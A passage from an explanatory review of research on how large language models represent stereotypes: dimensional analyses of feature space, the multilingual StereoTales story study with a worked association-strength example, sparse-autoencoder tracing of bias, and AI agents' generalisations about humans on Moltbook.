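In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) examined deeper layers of the models using 360 words and 32 axes. Three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions on the axes. When they analysed the axes themselves, three components explained just over 45% of the variance in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and just over 33% in one with 70 billion, compared with about 9% if the axes were unrelated. The same model can therefore look more or less low-dimensional depending on whether researchers analyse words or axes.

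Only the first component, Evaluation, closely matched its counterpart in people's ratings. The second and third matched less well individually, but the three components together spanned a similar space in people and models. This can happen when two sets of axes describe the same space but point in different directions. Names for the dimensions, such as "competence" and "warmth", are therefore less certain than the number of dimensions. This may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found different axes from Geng and colleagues.

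The overlap between axes also affects what models do. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed a model's representation of a word along one axis and then asked the model about another. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects were larger when the two axes pointed in more similar directions. Geng and colleagues didn't run such a test, so their results don't show whether Qwen uses its two main components when it writes. For people trying to remove bias, the side effects suggest that changing how warm a group seems may also change how honest or healthy it seems. But the experiments used general words like "army" and "city", and neither team tried this on social categories.

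### How the choice of traits changes the count

A study of faces shows most directly how much the number of dimensions depends on which traits are analysed. In *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces*, Lin, Keles and Adolphs (2021) had 1,500 people rate 100 faces on 100 traits and found four dimensions: warmth, competence, femininity and youth. They then ran two more analyses with the same participants and faces, using only 13 of the traits each time. They found two dimensions with traits chosen to match an earlier study that had found two, and three with traits that matched another earlier study.

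The faces were also all of white adults with neutral expressions, so a dimension for ethnicity could hardly have appeared.

The two components in Qwen are hard to apply to stereotypes because Geng and colleagues, who were studying personality, first removed scales about age, gender, nationality, physical appearance, occupation, class, religion and political party. Their analysis therefore had little chance of finding components like femininity or youth. The removed scales also cover most of what the stereotype taxonomy calls Appearance, Geography, Occupation and Social groups, and much of Status and Beliefs. Two components may summarise personality traits well, but we can't tell from these data whether two would be enough if the removed content were included.

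Some scales related to those dimensions remained, such as activist–nonpartisan and insider–outsider, and the model's agreement with people on these was among the lowest. The researchers attribute this to people placing most characters near the middle of such scales. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline had a similar difficulty with politics and left out the liberal–conservative scale because people's ratings varied too much.

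Other analyses of personality report different numbers of dimensions. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) analysed the probabilities that a model assigns to personality adjectives. Five factors explained 74.3% of the variance and resembled the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026) describes an analysis by Dodds and colleagues of human ratings from the same character quiz that Geng and colleagues used. With 464 traits and 2,000 characters, six dimensions explained 74.6% of the variance. Results of 59% for two components, 74% for five and 75% for six may not reflect very different data, because each further component explains some more variance and the researchers stopped at different points.

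A direct test for stereotypes would apply principal component analysis to a table with social categories as rows. Nicolas and Caliskan's word lists would allow a table of 87 categories, with the prevalence and direction of each of the fourteen dimensions as columns. The analysis would show how many patterns separate categories such as nurses, immigrants and the rich, and which content the leading components leave out. Researchers would have to repeat it for different kinds of categories, because the components, like the average prevalences, would depend on which categories are included.

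## Associations in stories and in languages other than English

The fourteen dimensions come from lists of characteristics that people and models gave when asked to describe groups. Most of those lists were in English and about groups that Americans had named. But few people ask a chatbot for a list of stereotypes, and many don't write to it in English. Nicolas and Caliskan partly addressed the first problem in 2025 by showing that a model's lists predicted some of the content of its stories. *StereoTales* addresses both problems on a larger scale, with about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

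### From one fact to a full profile

The researchers gave each model one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as playing golf or being in a car accident. The model wrote a story of about 200 words and invented the other details. The facts came from 19 attributes with 79 possible values between them, so each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories per language. Every value appeared with all 36 situations, so the situations alone can't explain why poor characters differ from rich ones.

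The prompt asked for details about the character's background and suggested topics such as education, religion and health, though it didn't ask for stereotypes. The stories therefore show which kind of education or religion the model chooses for which character, but not how often it would bring up these topics unprompted.

Three small language models then read each story and picked a value for every attribute from a fixed list. If they disagreed, or if the story didn't contain the information, the value was "unknown". When the researchers checked 30 stories by hand, the values matched their reading 87% of the time and contradicted it 5% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models answered "unknown" where a person could work out the value.

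### One association, step by step

One association that all 23 models produced is between a low income and a basic education, which means high school or less. There are three income levels, so each model wrote 3 × 36 × 10 = 1,080 stories in which the prompt set the character's income. Suppose the characters in one model's stories had these levels of education (the counts are invented):

| Income in the prompt | Basic | Undergraduate | Graduate | Total |
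|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 156 | 180 | 24 | 360 |
| Middle | 18 | 180 | 162 | 360 |
| High | 6 | 90 | 264 | 360 |
| All | 180 | 450 | 450 | 1,080 |

If income made no difference, we would expect 60 characters with a basic education in each row. The researchers first used Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could easily produce a table as uneven as this. They then measured how strongly the two attributes are related with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly related):

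V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of stories and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. To get χ², we take the difference between the actual and expected count in each of the nine cells, square it, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. The total is about 461, so V = √(461 ÷ (1,080 × 2)) ≈ 0.46. The researchers kept a pair of attributes only if V was at least 0.3 ÷ √(k − 1), or 0.21 for this table. They also corrected V for sample size, which makes almost no difference here.

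The second step looks for the particular values behind the relationship. For each pair of values, the researchers ran another Fisher test and calculated the lift:

lift = share of low-income characters with a basic education ÷ share of all characters with a basic education

In the example, the lift is 43.3% ÷ 16.7% = 2.6, the same as the *StereoTales* website gives for the real association. The researchers required a lift of at least 2, or twice the rate expected by chance.

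This rule is stricter for some attributes than for others. Low-income characters are a third of the total, so the lift can't be more than 3. Disability has only two values, and if half of the characters are disabled, the lift can't be more than 2. An association then passes only if the characteristic never appears among characters who aren't disabled. This may be why only one of the 118 harmful associations in the main analysis starts from a disability. When the researchers dropped the rule and analysed each language separately, disabled characters had a basic education about 1.6 times as often as expected, and this association was significant in all ten languages.

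### Which associations people found harmful

The researchers found 784 associations when they combined the languages and 1,469 when they analysed each language separately, for a total of 1,580 different associations. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each one reinforces a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and more capable models didn't produce fewer.

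Only about eight people rated each association, so individual ratings are unreliable. For example, the link from city life to having no children scored 4.3, higher than the link from being Jewish to working in business, finance or law (3.9). People can also consider an association harmful even if it is common in reality, as many thought the link between low income and basic education was.

The 23 models also rated how harmful the associations were, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's. The models rated associations about education, employment, income, age and religion as slightly less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. An auditor who used a model's ratings to decide which stereotypes matter might therefore pay too little attention to topics such as Status and Occupation.

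### Sorting the associations into the fourteen dimensions

*StereoTales* doesn't use the stereotype dimensions, so the table below illustrates how they might apply to the 24 harmful associations that at least 12 of the 23 models produced. In the table, the fact in the prompt is the social category, and the value the model added is the stereotype. The last column shows how common each dimension was in ChatGPT 3.5's word lists.

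| Dimension | Associations | Number | Share of ChatGPT's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Low income, manual work, Latin American, heterosexual or Christian → basic education | 5 | 20.9% |
| Occupation | Basic education → manual work; non-binary → the arts; renter → office support; low income → insecure job; conservative → retired | 5 | 3.5% |
| Family | Asexual → childless; progressive → single; unemployed → divorced; low income → widowed; the arts → living with a partner | 5 | Part of "Other" |
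| Beliefs | Farming → conservative; heterosexual → centrist; business, finance or law → Jewish | 3 | 10.2% |
| Health | Poor health or retired → disabled | 2 | 3.6% |
| Social groups | Conservative → over 65; basic education → middle-aged | 2 | 2.2% |
| Status | Unemployed → homeless | 1 | 9.4% |
| Geography | Christian → sub-Saharan African | 1 | 2.0% |

Some of these choices are debatable. A basic education could count as low Status instead of low Ability, in which case none of the 24 would be about Warmth or Competence. "Retired" could describe a person's age as well as their work. The five associations about marriage and children have their own dimension only in the 2025 version of the taxonomy.

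Among the harmless associations, the one between owning a home and having a high income fits Status easily, but the one linking farming to living in the countryside doesn't clearly fit any dimension. Geography is the closest, but its typical words, such as "foreign" and "Mexican", describe where people come from.

Fifteen of the 24 associations are outside the six dimensions that Fraser and colleagues used, which supports their argument that many harmful stereotypes are. Most of the models gave their characters these traits without being asked for stereotypes, and the raters found the patterns harmful.

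Morality and Sociability are missing from the table because all 19 attributes in the study are demographic. An association with friendliness, honesty or sadness could not appear, even if every poor character in the stories was dishonest.

In the stories, a value such as "Jewish" can be either the social category or the stereotype, a problem that rarely arises with lists of adjectives. When the prompt specified a career in business, finance or law, 12 models made the character Jewish unusually often, an association about Beliefs with a lift of 8.8. When the prompt specified a Jewish character, nine models chose such a career unusually often, an association about Occupation with a lift of only 2.4. The lifts probably differ because Jewish characters are otherwise rare, so a few more of them greatly increase the rate in relative terms, while careers in business and law are common anyway.

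### What changes with the language

Half of the 1,580 associations appeared only when the researchers analysed the languages separately. These are some of the harmful ones:

| Association | Languages out of ten |
|---|---|
| Low income → basic education | 10 |
| Non-binary → the arts | 10 |
| Conservative → retired | 10 |
| Jewish → business, finance or law | 9 |
| Countryside → illiterate | 6 |
| Business, finance or law → Jewish | 5 |
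| Unemployed → homeless | 4 |
| Asexual → South Asian | 2 |
| Basic education → Hindu | 1 |

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. Harmless ones, such as the link between old age and retirement, more often appeared in many languages. Languages from the same region shared more harmful associations. French, Italian and Dutch formed the clearest group, even though Dutch isn't closely related to the other two. Spanish and Portuguese formed a weaker group, perhaps because most of the characters in both were Latin American.

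Models can also associate the same label with different kinds of people in different languages. The researchers had expected fewer harmful associations about Christians in languages where most speakers are Christian, but they found more. They attribute this to the models often portraying Christians, in English for instance, as poor Latin American immigrants. In the English stories, 78% of Christian characters had low incomes, and 46% came from South or Central America, only somewhat more than the roughly 37% of all characters with a known origin. If the explanation is right, an association between Christians and a basic education is partly a stereotype about class and origin.

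These results show that an audit in English would miss many associations. The researchers used the same 19 attributes in every language, so the results don't show whether stereotypes in other languages need different dimensions. Caste wasn't one of the attributes, so the study couldn't detect associations with caste in the Hindi stories. The repeat of the human study in Spain and Colombia, which largely succeeded, tested the taxonomy outside the United States more directly because people described groups in their own words.

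### Stereotypes inside multilingual models

The same stereotype can affect a model's answers differently in different languages. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, give the example of a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone. The story didn't say who was uncomfortable with the phone, but when asked, a small Llama model chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch. In Turkish, it correctly answered that it couldn't tell. When the researchers added that the grandson was struggling, the model still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

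To find out what produces such answers, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break the numbers inside a model into many features, only some of which are active for any given word. They picked features that responded differently to the stereotypical answer ("grandfather") and the alternative ("grandson"). They then switched off one feature at a time and measured how the model's bias changed on the English, Spanish and Dutch parts of *SHADES*, a collection of stereotypes from 20 regions in 16 languages.

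Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across languages. None had similar effects across all six kinds of social category, which included age, disability and sexual orientation. If the models used one general competence feature for every group, we might expect switching it off to affect stereotypes about both old people and disabled people.

This is only weak evidence against the view that stereotypes have a few broad dimensions. Tumurchuluun and colleagues selected the features separately for each kind of category, which favours specialised features. The contrasting answers were also often names for people, such as "grandfather", rather than traits. Finally, a model could spread a broad dimension over many features, so that no single feature has a consistent effect.

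### How AI agents describe humans

The 87 categories in the taxonomy study did not include humans in general. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, studied this category on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. They searched over a million posts for sentences that generalise about humans, such as "humans are..." or "why do humans always...". GPT-5.1 classified 10,943 of these sentences as expressing a stereotype and assigned each to one main topic.

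The researchers started with morality, friendliness and competence, and added autonomy because agents often discuss whether humans are free or merely predictable. These four dimensions covered only 48% of the sentences. After reading 200 of the remaining sentences, the researchers divided the remainder into six more types and a small "unclear" group. The table gives each topic's share of all the sentences. The last column, again as an illustration, matches each topic to the nearest of the fourteen stereotype dimensions.

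| Topic | Share of sentences | Nearest of the fourteen |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 32.9% | Ability |
| How humans know and interpret things | 16.4% | Ability, in part |
| Habits and culture | 12.2% | None |
| Having a body, and what humans are | 8.6% | Health or Appearance, in part |
| Motives | 6.8% | Assertiveness, in part |
| Autonomy | 6.3% | Assertiveness |
| Feelings | 5.4% | Emotion |
| Morality | 4.4% | Morality |
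| Friendliness | 4.4% | Sociability |
| Roles in relation to others | 2.5% | Family or Occupation, in part |

Agents on Moltbook mention competence far more often than morality or friendliness, while the facets of Warmth and Competence were more evenly matched in the models' word lists. This is probably largely because the agents often discuss work that humans check or approve. Of the sentences about competence, 78% were negative, with agents typically complaining that humans are slow or forget things.

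The taxonomy fits this category less well than it fits nurses or the rich. In the last column, nearly everything from "habits and culture" to "motives" is a loose match or no match. Comparing humans with machines raises questions that rarely come up when people compare human groups, such as whether someone has a body or can choose freely. Still, the sentences don't establish a fifteenth dimension. Unlike the stereotype dictionaries, GPT-5.1 assigned only one topic to each sentence, and the six further types reflect the researchers' reading of 200 examples.

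We also can't learn from the posts what a model associates with humans when nobody has given it a role. Some of the agents write in character, so a post that calls humans slow may reflect a persona as much as the underlying model. The search for explicit generalisations also leaves out descriptions of particular people, the source of most of the associations in *StereoTales*.
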